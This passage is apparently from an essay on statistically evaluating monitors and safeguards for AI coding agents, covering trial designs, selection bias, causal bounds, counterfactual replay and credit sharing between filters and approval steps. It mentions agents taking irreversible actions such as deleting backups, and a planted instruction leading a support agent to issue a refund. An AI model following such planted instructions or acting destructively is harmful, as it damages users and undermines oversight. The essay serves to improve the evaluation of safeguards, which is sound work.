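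| Checks that found misbehaviour | 18.61% of 3,864 checks | 15.14% of 4,168 checks |
| Tool calls that failed | 5.29% | 5.07% |
| Tokens per session | – | 5.3% fewer |
| Engineer interventions per session | – | 4.2% fewer |

The team checked by hand tens of the judging model's verdicts behind the recovery rates and found a precision of 86%, so about one in seven of the recoveries the model reported may have been wrong. The model may also have missed some recoveries, since it counted unclear cases as failures.

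The trial ran Wink on live traffic. In a random subset of runs, Wink operated in shadow mode, recording what it found without intervening. In the other runs, it also sent corrections, and misbehaviour appeared in fewer of the later checks than in the shadow-mode runs.

The last three rows come from a trial that split live traffic in half for 15 days. Agents with Wink also finished 4.3% sooner, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.073). None of the trial's outcomes measured whether the finished code was correct.

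### How 91% recovery fits with a 4% effect

The 91% includes every agent that would have recovered anyway, probably even those that had already recovered when a late correction arrived.

The trial's figures compare the average across all sessions in two groups, including sessions in which Wink found nothing to correct. If flagged sessions account for a share *q* of all engineer interventions, and Wink reduces interventions in those sessions by a proportion *r*, the overall reduction is *q* × *r*. If *q* is 29%, an overall reduction of 4.2% means a reduction of about 14% in flagged sessions. If *q* is 60%, which is plausible for sessions in trouble, the reduction in flagged sessions is only 7%.

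This dilution explains part of the gap, but probably not all of it. If half of all failed tool calls occur in flagged sessions, Wink prevented about 8% of the failures in those sessions. Even allowing for failures before the first flag, that reduction would be surprisingly small if the corrections themselves had repaired nine problems in ten. Many of the agents would probably have recovered without a correction, but the trial can't be used to estimate how many.

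### Sorting runs by the number of corrections

The paper's headline figure of 90% is for runs with a single correction, but the number of corrections depends on what the agent did after the first one. An agent that recovered needed no second correction, but if it kept looping, Wink probably sent one, which moved the run out of the single-correction group.

Suppose corrections have no effect and 1,000 runs each receive one. In 600 of them, the problem goes away on its own before the next check. Wink detects the problem again in 360 of the other 400 and sends a second correction. The group that received only one correction then contains 600 recovered runs and 40 unrecovered ones, so its recovery rate is 94% even though the correction had no effect.

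In the shadow-mode test, Wink checked every five steps. At that interval, about three more checks fall within the 15 steps that the judge reads. A run usually stays in the single-correction group only if those checks find no misbehaviour. Because the judge looks for the same misbehaviour, the group's definition almost guarantees a high recovery rate. Combining the two groups removes this selection and changes the ranking.

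| Problem | One correction | Several corrections | All corrected runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning problems | 94.3% | 73.8% | 79.6% |
| Tool-call failures | 91.6% | 87.9% | 90.3% |
| Specification drift | 87.8% | 78.5% | 83.5% |
| All | 90.9% | 79.1% | 84.9% |

Reasoning problems have the highest recovery rate among runs with one correction but the lowest overall, probably because runs stuck in a persistent loop receive repeated corrections and are therefore excluded from the single-correction group. Evaluators can avoid this bias by grouping runs only by facts they recorded before the first correction, such as the type of problem.

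### Repeated checks and assigned groups

Nanda and colleagues report a p-value of 0.00003 for the shadow-mode comparison. Their test treats all 8,032 checks as independent, but the checks came from only 1,470 runs. An agent that is looping at one check may well be looping at the next. If each run has *m* checks and the correlation between two checks in the same run is ρ, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of

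1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

which statisticians call the design effect. With about 5.5 checks per run, a correlation of 0.2 raises the p-value to 0.0025 and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 0.02. Unequal run lengths make the problem worse. If the standard deviation of the number of checks were as large as its mean, any correlation above about 0.35 would push the p-value past 0.05. The reduction is probably real, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the published figure implies. Calculating one score per run, or resampling whole runs, would give a fairer test.

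The detector may also work differently in the two groups. Its input includes the run's history, so it may flag an old loop again after the agent has stopped looping. In corrected runs, that history also contains the correction, which may make the detector less likely to flag the old loop. Part of the fall from 18.61% to 15.14% could therefore come from the correction's effect on the detector rather than on the agent.

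The 15-day trial seems to have a sounder test. If Meta had treated every tool call as independent, a difference between 5.29% and 5.07% would have produced the reported p-value of 0.0096 with about 136,000 calls in each group. The corrected runs alone would exceed that number if each had 13 calls, and many were probably longer. Meta's analysis therefore probably allowed for some dependence between calls.

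A trial should also compare the groups as they were randomised. An intention-to-treat analysis counts every session in its assigned group, even if Wink found nothing, the correction came late or the agent ignored it. Because the corrected sessions had already run into trouble, comparing only those sessions with the whole control group would make Wink look harmful, and excluding them would make it look better than it is.

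Trials can randomly assign conversations, users or whole teams. Most live experiments on Khanmigo, an AI tutor, assign conversations, according to *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (2026). This gives more independent data, but one student may meet both versions, which works if nothing carries over between conversations. If a safeguard changes how people use the agent, for instance by making them less watchful, an evaluator should assign users or whole teams and accept fewer independent units.

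### Randomising only the response

A trial of a monitor is more informative if the detector runs in both groups and only the correction is randomised. The evaluator can then compare flagged runs across the groups, and the untreated group shows how often agents recover without the correction. Meta may already have the data to estimate this rate. At a prevalence of 29%, its 711 shadow-mode runs would include about 206 with a flag, and the judge could read the 15 steps after each first flag. By the earlier sample-size formula, about 118 flagged runs per group are enough to distinguish a recovery rate of 85% from one of 70%.

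This design also needs less traffic. Suppose Wink flags a tenth of runs and raises their success rate from 60% to 80%, while the others succeed 90% of the time. Comparing all runs means detecting a difference between 87% and 89%, which takes about 4,100 runs per group. Comparing only flagged runs takes 78 flagged runs per group, or about 780 runs of total traffic for each group.

Companies that test websites call this a triggered analysis. *Zero to Hero* (Deng, Kanai and colleagues, 2021) gives a rule of thumb that it cuts the variance about 20-fold when 5% of users trigger the feature. To get the effect across all traffic, the evaluator multiplies the effect among triggered cases by the share that trigger.

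In Meta's 15-day trial, the whole system was switched off for the control group, so nobody knows which of that group's runs Wink would have flagged. Dividing the overall effect by the flagged share still gives the average effect among flagged runs, provided the monitor doesn't affect unflagged runs, but it doesn't make the evidence more precise. Deng and colleagues recover much of the lost precision by reweighting the control group to resemble treated users who never triggered the feature. Any remaining difference between those two sets of users should be noise, which the method subtracts from the main estimate. In one real experiment, this cut the variance by a factor of 60.

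A triggered analysis assumes that treatment doesn't affect who triggers, as *Network experimentation at scale* (2020) states. In agent runs, this holds for the first flag but not for later ones, which a correction can prevent. The simplest trial therefore randomises each run at its first flag and keeps that assignment until the run ends. Time should be measured from the flag in both groups, because counting from the delivery of the correction could leave out treated agents that recovered while Wink was still generating it.

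### Randomising at every decision point

An operator who wants to know which corrections help, and when, can run a micro-randomised trial, which randomises whether the safeguard acts at each point where it could. Randomly assigning whole runs gives only one comparison per run.

The micro-randomised trial comes from mobile health, where researchers use it to decide when a phone should send advice. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021) describes HeartSteps, a six-week trial of an app that encouraged 37 sedentary adults to walk more. Five times a day, the app sent an activity suggestion with a probability of 60%, and a wristband counted the person's steps over the next half hour. Each person provided up to 210 decision points.

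The quantity that the trial estimates, or its estimand, is the causal excursion effect. Let *A*ₜ be 1 if the app sends a suggestion at decision point *t* and 0 if it doesn't, and let *Y*ₜ₊₁ be the outcome shortly afterwards. The effect is

β(*t*, *s*) = E[*Y*ₜ₊₁(*Ā*ₜ₋₁, 1) − *Y*ₜ₊₁(*Ā*ₜ₋₁, 0) | *I*ₜ = 1, *S*ₜ = *s*].

*Ā*ₜ₋₁ is all the earlier random choices, *I*ₜ = 1 means either option is acceptable at this point, and *S*ₜ is any feature of the situation that interests the researcher, such as the day of the study. The formula compares two brief departures from the schedule, called excursions, one in which the suggestion is sent now and one in which it isn't. *Estimating Time-Varying Causal Excursion Effect in Mobile Health with Binary Outcomes* (2019) extends the idea to yes-or-no outcomes, so it suits questions such as whether an agent has left its loop.

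A suggestion in HeartSteps raised the step count by about 14% on average (95% interval −1% to 31%). The estimated effect was 66% on the first day and 16% halfway through the trial, perhaps because people got used to the messages. A similar trial could test whether an agent's fifth correction has a smaller effect than its first.

For a monitor like Wink, each flag would be a decision point, and the outcome could be whether the problem is gone ten steps later. If the probability of sending a correction is constant, the simplest estimate is the recovery rate after flags that led to a correction minus the rate after flags that did not. As in the shadow-mode test, the standard error has to account for several flags coming from the same run.

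The estimated effect of a correction also depends on how often the trial withholds corrections. If the trial randomly withholds half of them, it measures the effect of one more correction on an agent that has received about half of the earlier ones. If the monitor always responded, the same correction might have a smaller effect because the agent had already received several, or a larger effect because the earlier ones had kept the run on track.

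Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, applied micro-randomisation to AI agents, though on benchmarks rather than live traffic. Each time the agent proposed a tool call, a virtual coin toss decided whether a stronger model would review it first. They distinguish three effects:

- the effect of one review when chance also decides the later ones
- the effect of one review when no others follow
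- the gain from always reviewing a certain kind of call, compared with never reviewing any

Randomisation identifies the first of these with few further assumptions. Estimating the other two also requires a model of how the effect varies between situations. Sawarni and colleagues tested such a model by using 2,280 randomised runs of a shop assistant to predict the gains from nine review policies. They then tried each policy directly in 456 runs, and the direct result fell within the predicted 95% interval for eight of the nine.

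Their second benchmark, a simulated phone, shows why an operator might want this much detail. For an agent built on GPT-5 nano, reviewing a call in the time-and-calculation category raised the score by 1.8 points (−0.2 to 3.8). For calls within that category that construct a timestamp, review raised the score by 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). The researchers examined 49 overlapping groups of calls without correcting for multiple comparisons, so two or three intervals would be expected to exclude zero even if review had no effect. They recommend using such results to choose targets for a separate trial.

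### When an operator can't withhold the safeguard

A randomised trial of a safeguard deliberately leaves some problems alone, which is easiest to justify when nobody knows whether the safeguard helps. Even a plausible safeguard may not. In *Impact of an Electronic Alert in Combination with a Care Bundle*, 30-day mortality among hospital patients with acute kidney injury fell from 36.7% to 30.5% after the hospital introduced electronic alerts. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, randomised 2,208 patients to an alert or usual care. Doctors changed their treatment after alerts, but patients did no better. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, pooled 13 studies and found no reduction in deaths, although fewer patients got worse. Withholding the alert therefore probably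 did little harm to the trial's control patients.

It would be hard to defend withholding a safeguard from an agent that is about to delete a customer's only backup, just to see whether it would stop on its own. Trials usually avoid this problem by randomising only where both intervening and not intervening are acceptable. HeartSteps, a trial of activity suggestions sent by phone, never sent one when the phone's sensors indicated that the person might be driving. A coding monitor could always block destructive commands and randomise only its messages about loops. Such a trial would provide no evidence about the effect of blocking destructive commands, because the monitor would never let them through.

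Most errors in coding sessions seem mild enough to allow randomised trials of safeguards. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something an agent had done. About 90% led only to lost effort or trust, 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 (0.07%) caused damage that was hard to reverse. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public interface are irreversible. These rates are low partly because of existing protections. Developers were correcting the agents in the first study, and about 80% of actions in the second came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard. Withholding a redundant warning from a supervised agent is therefore safer than withholding the only warning from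 an agent working alone.

Another option is to delay some corrections at random. When the monitor raises a flag, the system randomly assigns the agent to receive the correction immediately or five steps later. Any recovery in the delayed group during those five steps is spontaneous, and computer-use agents that recover unaided often do so within two steps. The trial can measure the benefit of an immediate correction over a delayed one, but not over no correction, because every agent eventually gets one. This design suits loops and wasted effort, but not damage that can happen in a single step.

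An operator who intends to give everyone the safeguard can introduce it to teams in random order. Teams still waiting serve as the control group, and comparing them with treated teams in the same week removes the effect of model updates and seasonal changes. Ordinary staged releases seldom work this way. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) announced that automated checks would replace manual approval by default for several subscription plans, with enterprise customers to follow. Enterprise customers differ from individual subscribers in many ways, so they aren't a fair control group, but randomising the start date within each plan would have created one.

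If even a short delay is unacceptable, the evaluator can compare two active safeguards. For example, the system could block every dangerous command and randomly select which blocks come with an explanation to the agent. This measures the effect of adding the explanation, but not the effect of the block itself.

### What interruptions by developers can show

Developers also act as a safeguard when they stop an agent, and several large datasets from 2026 record how often they do. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, interrupted it in 4.5% of turns and objected to its output in about 46%. In Anthropic's data, new users interrupted in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%.

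Users didn't make these interruptions at random. In a survey for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% of developers reported watching the agent's output and stepping in when needed, mainly when the agent strayed from the task. Interrupted sessions were therefore likely to be already going worse than others, and simply comparing the two groups could make a useful interruption look harmful. Some interruptions also had nothing to do with errors, such as the 7% in Anthropic's classification that occurred because the user had enough help to continue alone.

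Tang and colleagues report that, among the problems visibly resolved in their sessions, agents resolved 91% after the developer objected and only 3% unprompted. The 3% doesn't measure how often agents recover by themselves, because the study counted a problem only if the developer objected to it, which left out any mistake the agent noticed and fixed first. Also, 91% of all the problems counted had no visible resolution in the log.

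A fall in interruptions is also ambiguous without random assignment. Among Anthropic's staff, human interventions fell 39%, from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, between August and December 2025, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. Better models, different tasks and growing trust could all have contributed. The 4.2% drop in Meta's trial is much smaller but is better evidence of a safeguard's effect, because both groups worked during the same 15 days. Baumann and colleagues found that developers kept more of the agent's code when the agent wrote nearly all of it, but caution that this may reflect either better code or less scrutiny.

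Such records can still help an operator plan a trial by showing which problems are common enough to study and where people already expect a check. To measure the effect of interruptions, the operator can randomise whether the editor alerts the developer to a flag. Suppose alerts raise the share of flagged sessions with an interruption from 10% to 30%, and raise the success rate across all flagged sessions by 4 percentage points. If alerts affect success only by prompting interruptions, the extra interruptions raised the success rate by 4/0.20, or 20 percentage points, in the sessions where they occurred.

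## Assigning credit in a single case

After a near miss, a reviewer usually wants to know whether the safeguard saved that particular run. For example, an agent may begin to loop, receive advice from a monitor, and then finish the job. A trial of the monitor gives its average effect over many runs, which limits the possible answers but can't settle whether the advice saved this one.

### Bounds on the probability of necessity

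The reviewer's question is about the probability of necessity (PN), the chance that a treated run that ended well would have ended badly untreated. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out how far data can pin it down. Let *t* be the share of treated runs that end well in a randomised trial, and *u* the share of untreated runs that do. Then

max(0, (*t* − *u*)/*t*) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, (1 − *u*)/*t*).

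Both limits follow from the four types of run. If *r* is the share of rescues and *d* the share of disruptions, PN is *r*/*t*, because rescues are the treated successes that needed the treatment. In the trial, *r* − *d* = *t* − *u*, and *d* can't be negative, so *r* is at least *t* − *u*. Rescues also can't outnumber the treated successes, *t*, or the untreated failures, 1 − *u*. In the earlier 100-run example, with success rates of 80% and 60%, PN must lie between 25% and 50%. The true value was 37.5%, which can't be calculated from the two success rates alone.

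When Ji and colleagues branched runs at 200 points, agents recovered 60.5% of the time with Sentry's advice and 33.5% without it. The advice was therefore necessary for at least 54 of the 121 recoveries with advice (27/60.5, or 45%) and possibly for all of them. Sampling error makes the 45% lower limit uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 33% to 54%. The upper limit of 100% is hard to believe, because it would require the advice to have prevented every recovery that would have happened unaided.

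The lower limit equals 1 − *u*/*t*, so it exceeds 50% only when treated runs succeed more than twice as often as untreated ones. Tian and Pearl note that courts have used a doubling of risk to decide whether an exposure "more probably than not" caused someone's illness. Sentry's ratio is 1.8, so its trial doesn't quite prove that the advice was probably necessary for a typical recovery.

No safeguard can pass that test if agents recover unaided more than half the time. The computer-use agents that Duan and colleagues studied recovered from 54.8% of their errors. If a perfect safeguard had acted on every error, both limits would equal 45.2%, and the typical recovery would probably have happened without it.

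### When the lower limit is the answer

Epidemiologists call (*t* − *u*)/*t* the attributable fraction. Tian and Pearl consider the name misleading, because the ratio measures causation only under two assumptions. The treated and untreated groups must be comparable, which randomisation ensures. The treatment must also never have the opposite effect, which for a safeguard means that it never causes a disruption. If both assumptions hold, *d* is zero, the average effect consists entirely of rescues, and PN equals the lower limit.

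If there are disruptions, the same average effect requires more rescues, and

PN = (*t* − *u* + *d*)/*t*.

For example, if Sentry's advice disrupted 5% of runs, PN would be 53% instead of 45%. In the household tasks that Xiao and colleagues ran with out-of-date observations, there were 17 rescues and 10 disruptions. An evaluator who assumed no disruptions would infer only seven rescues from the net gain.

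A safeguard can have a high PN without improving the success rate. Suppose half of all runs would succeed without a safeguard, and the safeguard reverses every outcome. Its PN is 100%, but its average effect is zero because it causes as many failures as it prevents. An operator deciding whether to keep a safeguard should look at the average effect.

Reviewers also ask about runs that ended badly. The same reasoning gives limits for those, shown here with Sentry's rates.

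| What happened | What the reviewer asks | Possible range |
|---|---|---|
| Advice, then recovery | Would the agent have failed without it? | 45% to 100% |
| No advice, then failure | Would advice have saved the run? | 41% to 91% |
| Advice, then failure | Would the agent have recovered without it? | 0% to 85% |

Tian and Pearl call the quantity in the middle row the probability of sufficiency. The range in the bottom row is wide because the trial can't rule out disruptions.

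### Narrower bounds

Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, derives narrower bounds from other measured characteristics, which for an agent could include the type of failure. Suppose half of Sentry's cases were loops, where advice raised recovery from 10% to 70%, and the rest were unsupported claims, where it lowered recovery from 57% to 51%. The overall recovery rates would still be 33.5% without advice and 60.5% with it, but the range for the probability that advice caused a given recovery would shrink to between 50% and 93%. If the type of failure were known, the range would be 86% to 100% for a loop and 0% to 84% for an unsupported claim. The evaluator has to record the type before the advice arrives, since the advice could change a later classification. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) narrows the range using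 partial knowledge of how the variables affect one another.

Another option is to combine a trial with records of what people do when they can choose. Tian and Pearl illustrate this with an invented lawsuit over a drug. In the trial, 1.6% of patients given the drug die, compared with 1.4% of the others, so the lower limit on the chance that the drug caused a given patient's death is only 12.5%. Outside the trial, half of patients choose the drug, and 0.2% of those who take it die, compared with 2.8% of those who don't.

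Non-users make up half of the population, and their deaths alone equal 1.4% of the whole population. The trial found the same death rate when nobody takes the drug. Therefore, none of the people who chose the drug would have died without it, and the drug killed every user who died.

An operator could do the same calculation for a safeguard that some teams switch on by choice, if a trial also measured the untreated rate across all teams. The conclusion in the lawsuit depends on two small rates matching exactly, so real data would have to be very precise to support an equally strong conclusion.

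### Replaying the run

Bounds apply to a group of similar runs. A person or a model can read the log of a single run, but logs are poor evidence of cause. On Who&When, a benchmark for identifying which step caused a failure, the best accuracy that Shah cites is about 14%. The benchmark's labels are also doubtful. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 Who&When cases and found the labelled step uncertain in 14. GPT-5 identified the labelled step in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones.

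Replay tests a suspected cause by changing it and running the agent again. Causal Agent Replay (Shah), DoVer (Ma and colleagues) and CausalFlow (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) all use replay to find the cause of a failure, but the same method could test whether a safeguard caused a success.

| Tool | What it changes | How it reruns | Main result | Unchanged rerun? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal Agent Replay | An action, a tool result, the context or the model | The agent continues many times, with simulated tools | Found the planted causes in synthetic tests | Yes |
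| CausalFlow | One step, with three proposed corrections | Runs the code in programming tasks; elsewhere, a model predicts the outcome | Repaired 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%) | No |
| DoVer | The coordinating agent's plan or instructions | Restores a checkpoint and continues three times | 17.6% to 49.0% of continuations succeeded | No |

Causal Agent Replay (Shah) returns to a step, lets the unchanged agent choose again, and measures how often the run still fails. This measures spontaneous recovery from that step. Choosing again at an early step also reruns every later choice, so a harmless early step can look important. Shah therefore blames the latest step at which choosing again still makes a statistically clear difference. For example, a support agent might read a planted instruction, decide to give a refund, and then issue it. Letting the agent decide again may prevent the refund, but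 the outcome is settled by the time it calls the refund tool, so Shah blames the decision.

The rule found the right step in a synthetic three-step example with a known cause, but a real agent's run is far more complex. The answer may also depend on the number of reruns, since more reruns can reveal smaller effects at later steps.

In CausalFlow, Bonagiri and colleagues have a model write three corrected versions of each step, and they hold the step responsible if any version turns the failure into a success. On programming tasks, the original code would fail the same tests again, so a corrected version that passes made the difference. But the agent might also have written working code if asked to try again. The paper's repair rate of zero for a single plain attempt is true by definition and doesn't come from rerunning the failures.

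In the CausalFlow paper's test on 1,319 school maths problems, the agent failed 330 when it wrote its work in the structured format that CausalFlow needs. The same model failed only 157 in a single attempt without the format, so that attempt must have solved at least 173 of the 330. CausalFlow repaired the same number. Dropping the format probably helped, so the plain attempt wasn't an unchanged rerun, but the result suggests that many of the failures didn't need a targeted repair.

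The repair prompt also included the correct answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. In a separate test, removing the answer lowered the success rate of proposed repairs by 21 percentage points on hard web questions and 6 points on medical browsing. It made almost no difference in maths and raised the rate by 6 points in programming.

In DoVer, Ma and colleagues split a failed run wherever the coordinating agent made a new plan, guessed which step in each part was faulty, and rewrote the coordinator's message at that step. Of the runs that continued from the rewritten messages, 17.6%, 17.6% and 27.5% succeeded on three sets of general-assistant and web tasks, and 49.0% succeeded on maths problems.

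The main DoVer experiments include no continuations from the same checkpoints with the original message. They compare DoVer with two methods that give the agent feedback at the end of a failed run, neither of which rescued any of 26 cases. This comparison doesn't measure how often the agent would recover on its own from the earlier checkpoint. In *ReplayRCA*, unchanged continuations from random steps succeeded 27.7% of the time, so spontaneous recovery could account for much of DoVer's success. The maths result is especially open to regression to the mean because the agents had solved 91% of the problems at the first attempt.

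DoVer calls a guess about the faulty step validated if at least two of the three continuations succeed. If unchanged continuations succeeded 27.7% of the time, a useless edit would pass that test in about 19% of cases. Ma and colleagues validated 15%, 16% and 35% of their guesses on the three sets of assistant and web tasks. Their rejected guesses are more convincing evidence, because lucky successes can't produce a rejection. In one case, DoVer told a web agent to open a file it had already opened. The agent did so and still failed, which counted against the guess that not opening the file was the problem.

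### Removing the safeguard from one run

*Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, calculates an event's contribution as the score of the original run minus the score of a rerun without the event. To apply this to a warning, the reviewer restores the state just before the warning, omits the warning, and lets the agent continue.

When an agent's actions are sampled, rerunning it without a warning can make a useless warning look effective. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of recovering from its current state, with or without the warning. It gets the warning and happens to recover. The reviewer removes the warning, reruns the agent 20 times and sees 14 failures. But 20 reruns with the warning would also produce about 14 failures, so the result doesn't show a 70% chance that the warning saved the run.

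The reviewer therefore has to rerun both versions. The two success rates give the warning's average effect at that exact state, and Tian and Pearl's formula then gives limits on PN for this run. This takes a lot of computing. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues needed 35,840 continuations to run 32 at every saved point of 20 failed robot runs, for two interventions.

### Replay with the same random numbers

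Rerunning the agent with new random draws mixes the warning's effect with luck. A more direct approach is to keep the original luck and change only the warning. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, do this for generated text. Their software draws a random number *U* for every possible next token and picks the token with the largest value of

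log(probability) + *U*.

When *U* is drawn from a Gumbel distribution, each token is picked with exactly its assigned probability. The software saves enough information to recreate the random numbers at every position, so it can continue with the same numbers after someone edits the text, which reusing a seed doesn't guarantee.

In one example, Llama 3 wrote a story about Captain Lyra. When the researchers changed the name to Maeve and reused the random numbers, the next sentence stayed the same, but the plot later diverged and the ending changed from sad to happy. Across 4,000 edited texts, continuations stayed closer to the originals with the same random numbers than with new ones.

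The method gives a definite answer for each run, but the answer depends on how the software turns random numbers into choices. Suppose a looping agent either moves on or rereads a file, and it moves on 30% of the time without a warning and 60% with one. The software divides the range from 0 to 1 between the two options in proportion to their probabilities, draws a random number in that range, and picks the option whose part contains the number.

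| How the software orders the options | Moves on without warning if the number is | Moves on with warning if the number is | PN |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Move on" always first | below 0.3 | below 0.6 | 50% |
| Likelier option first | above 0.7 | below 0.6 | 100% |

If "move on" always comes first, half of the numbers that make the warned agent move on would also have made the unwarned agent move on, whereas none would have if the likelier option comes first. The agent behaves identically on average under both rules, so no number of ordinary trials could distinguish the rules. The two answers, zero and one half, are the lower and upper limits from Tian and Pearl's formula.

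If the operator knows which rule the software used and kept the random numbers, replay can reconstruct what that software would have done. But a difference between 50% and 100% that depends on the order of a list is weak evidence about the warning's effect.

Chatzi and colleagues' rule has counterfactual stability, which means that if a change raises the chosen token's probability relative to every alternative, the software will still choose that token. In a single choice between two actions, a warning that makes the good action more likely can therefore never disrupt a good choice. The rule builds in the no-disruption assumption and so gives the lower limit, 50% in this example. Chatzi and colleagues acknowledge criticism that whether stability is appropriate depends on the application.

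*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) shows how to infer random numbers that could have produced the observed text when nobody saved the original ones. Many sets of numbers usually fit the same text, so the method gives a range of possible continuations. It still assumes the Gumbel rule.

Agents add another difficulty, because the same token can mean different actions in different situations. In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) give the example of a game in which option 2 means hiding from a bear in one scene and confronting a lion in another. If the agent picks option 2 in the first scene, reusing the token-level randomness makes option 2 more likely in the second, although the agent's first choice was cautious. Their method instead carries over the meaning of the choice and needs only samples from the model.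 The answer then depends on who defines categories such as "cautious" and how.

Shah considers shared random numbers hard to use once two runs have diverged, and leaves them for future work. For now, comparing success rates with and without the warning is easier to defend, though it can't show exactly what would have happened in the original run.

### Credit among overlapping safeguards

Suppose an agent faces 100 attacks, and its model declines 60 of them. A filter and a human approval step would each catch the same 25 of the other 40. The filter alone would catch another 5, approval alone would catch 5 more, and the last 5 would get past both.

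With neither the filter nor approval, 40 attacks do harm. With either one alone, 10 do, and with both, 5 do. The filter therefore prevents 30 harms on its own but only 5 when approval is already in place. The numbers for approval are the same.

For the 25 attacks that both safeguards would catch, each safeguard's probability of necessity is zero, because removing either one alone changes nothing. Removing both, however, would let all 25 through. Tian and Pearl warn that these probabilities are too crude for processes with several stages. Using logs doesn't solve the problem, because whichever safeguard acts first gets credit for all 25.

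The Shapley value, a method from game theory, credits each safeguard with the average number of harms it prevents across every order in which the operator could add the safeguards. The filter prevents 30 harms if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, for an average of 17.5. Approval also gets 17.5, so the credit adds up to the 35 harms prevented. This is the same as crediting each safeguard with the 5 harms that only it would prevent, plus half of the 25 that either would prevent alone.

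| Decision | Relevant figure for the filter |
|---|---|
| Whether to add the filter when there is no approval step | 30 harms prevented |
| Whether to remove the filter and keep approval | 5 harms prevented |
| How to divide credit or a shared budget between the two | 17.5 harms prevented |

The Shapley value doesn't predict the result of any actual change, so it is the wrong number for deciding which safeguard to remove. The figure of 5 can also mislead if two teams use it separately. Each could reasonably decide that its own safeguard prevents only 5 harms and switch it off, and together they would let through another 35 harms.

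Shah uses the Shapley value to divide blame among the steps of a run. In one synthetic test, a run failed only if two steps both went wrong, so correcting either step would have prevented the failure. Testing one step at a time assigned more than the total blame available. The Shapley calculation gave the two steps 0.44 and 0.45, close to the correct equal split of 0.91, and gave an irrelevant third step almost nothing.

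An evaluator needs results for every combination of safeguards to calculate these values exactly. Two safeguards have 4 combinations, and ten have 1,024. Shah's software reduces the work by sampling random orders. Running each combination is safer than inferring its results from logs, because people may approve requests less carefully when they know that a filter has already checked them. The evaluator could also assign credit to the model's refusals, but would need to test how many of the 60 declined attacks the filter and the approver would have caught.

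## What comparison groups showed about older safety systems

Evaluators of speed cameras, hospital teams and aircraft equipment also had to estimate how many good outcomes would have happened anyway. Adding a comparison group often changed their estimate of the benefit, sometimes by more than half. Several of their methods are easier to apply to software agents, because an engineer can copy an agent and run it again, but agents change much faster than roads or hospitals.

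### Speed cameras after bad years

Britain expanded its use of speed cameras rapidly between 2001 and 2005. The national evaluation compared each of more than 4,000 camera sites with its own record from a baseline period, usually three years long, before the camera began operating. Local Transport Today's *Cameras 'do save lives'* (2010) gives the main results as falls of 42% in deaths and serious injuries and 22% in injury collisions. But a site usually qualified for a camera only if it had enough recent collisions, and the qualifying years often overlapped with the baseline.

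*The Effectiveness of Speed Cameras* (Allsop, 2010) describes a simple check for regression to the mean, using figures from the three years before the baseline. The areas that supplied figures for serious casualties or collisions recorded 757 in the earlier period and 910 in the baseline. Given the national downward trend, the baseline figure should have been about 681. The other 229, a quarter of the total, were probably mostly bad luck that would not have lasted. An engineer can run the same check on an agent's logs by looking up how the selected tasks went before the failures that got them selected.

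The national evaluation made its own correction with the empirical Bayes method, which estimates how many crashes a site would have had without a camera by combining its record with the average for similar sites. Let *x* be the site's crash count, μ the average count at similar sites and σ² the variance of the underlying crash rates among them. If crashes at each site occur independently, the standard estimate is

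*w*μ + (1 − *w*)*x*, where *w* = μ/(μ + σ²).

This is Galton's formula with a correlation of 1 − *w*. Suppose similar sites average 4 crashes in three years, with a variance of 4, so that *w* is one half. A site that had 10 crashes would be expected to have 7 in the next three years without a camera. If it has 5 after a camera is installed, crashes have fallen 50% from the earlier count but 29% from the expected 7.

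The evaluators had enough data to apply the correction to 216 urban sites. A fixed site has a permanent camera, while police visit a mobile site from time to time.

| Site and type of collision | Reduction, allowing for trend | Reduction, allowing for trend and regression |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, all injury collisions | 18.8% | 16.6% |
| Fixed, fatal or serious collisions | 38.9% | 23.5% |
| Mobile, all injury collisions | 26.0% | 19.4% |
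| Mobile, fatal or serious collisions | 51.6% | 17.6% |

The correction was largest for the most serious collisions, which are rarer and therefore more subject to chance. The same is likely true of agents, where the failures that matter most are often the rarest.

The correction depends on knowing the average for sites that really are similar, and one analyst quoted by Allsop would make it only if someone else supplied that average. The evaluators used ordinary main roads in six counties, matched on traffic, length and junctions. Camera sites also needed a history of speed-related collisions, and local engineers and police had picked them from a longer list. Allsop therefore thinks the camera sites were more dangerous than the comparison roads to begin with, which would make the correction too large. In the example above, raising the average for similar sites from 4 to 6 raises the expected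 count to 7.6 and the camera's estimated effect from 29% to 34%.

Changes in traffic speed provide a separate check. At mobile urban sites, average speed fell by about 3.5%. Deaths and serious injuries vary with roughly the cube of average speed, so they should have fallen by about 10%. Extending the regression correction to all mobile urban sites also gives about 10%, compared with 35% before the correction. Allsop considers both estimates too low and settles on 15% to 30%, but the agreement between them seems a good reason to favour the bottom of that range. He estimates a 35% to 40% reduction at fixed urban sites. Overall, even after the correction, he estimates that the cameras prevented 800 to 1,300 deaths and serious injuries in a year.

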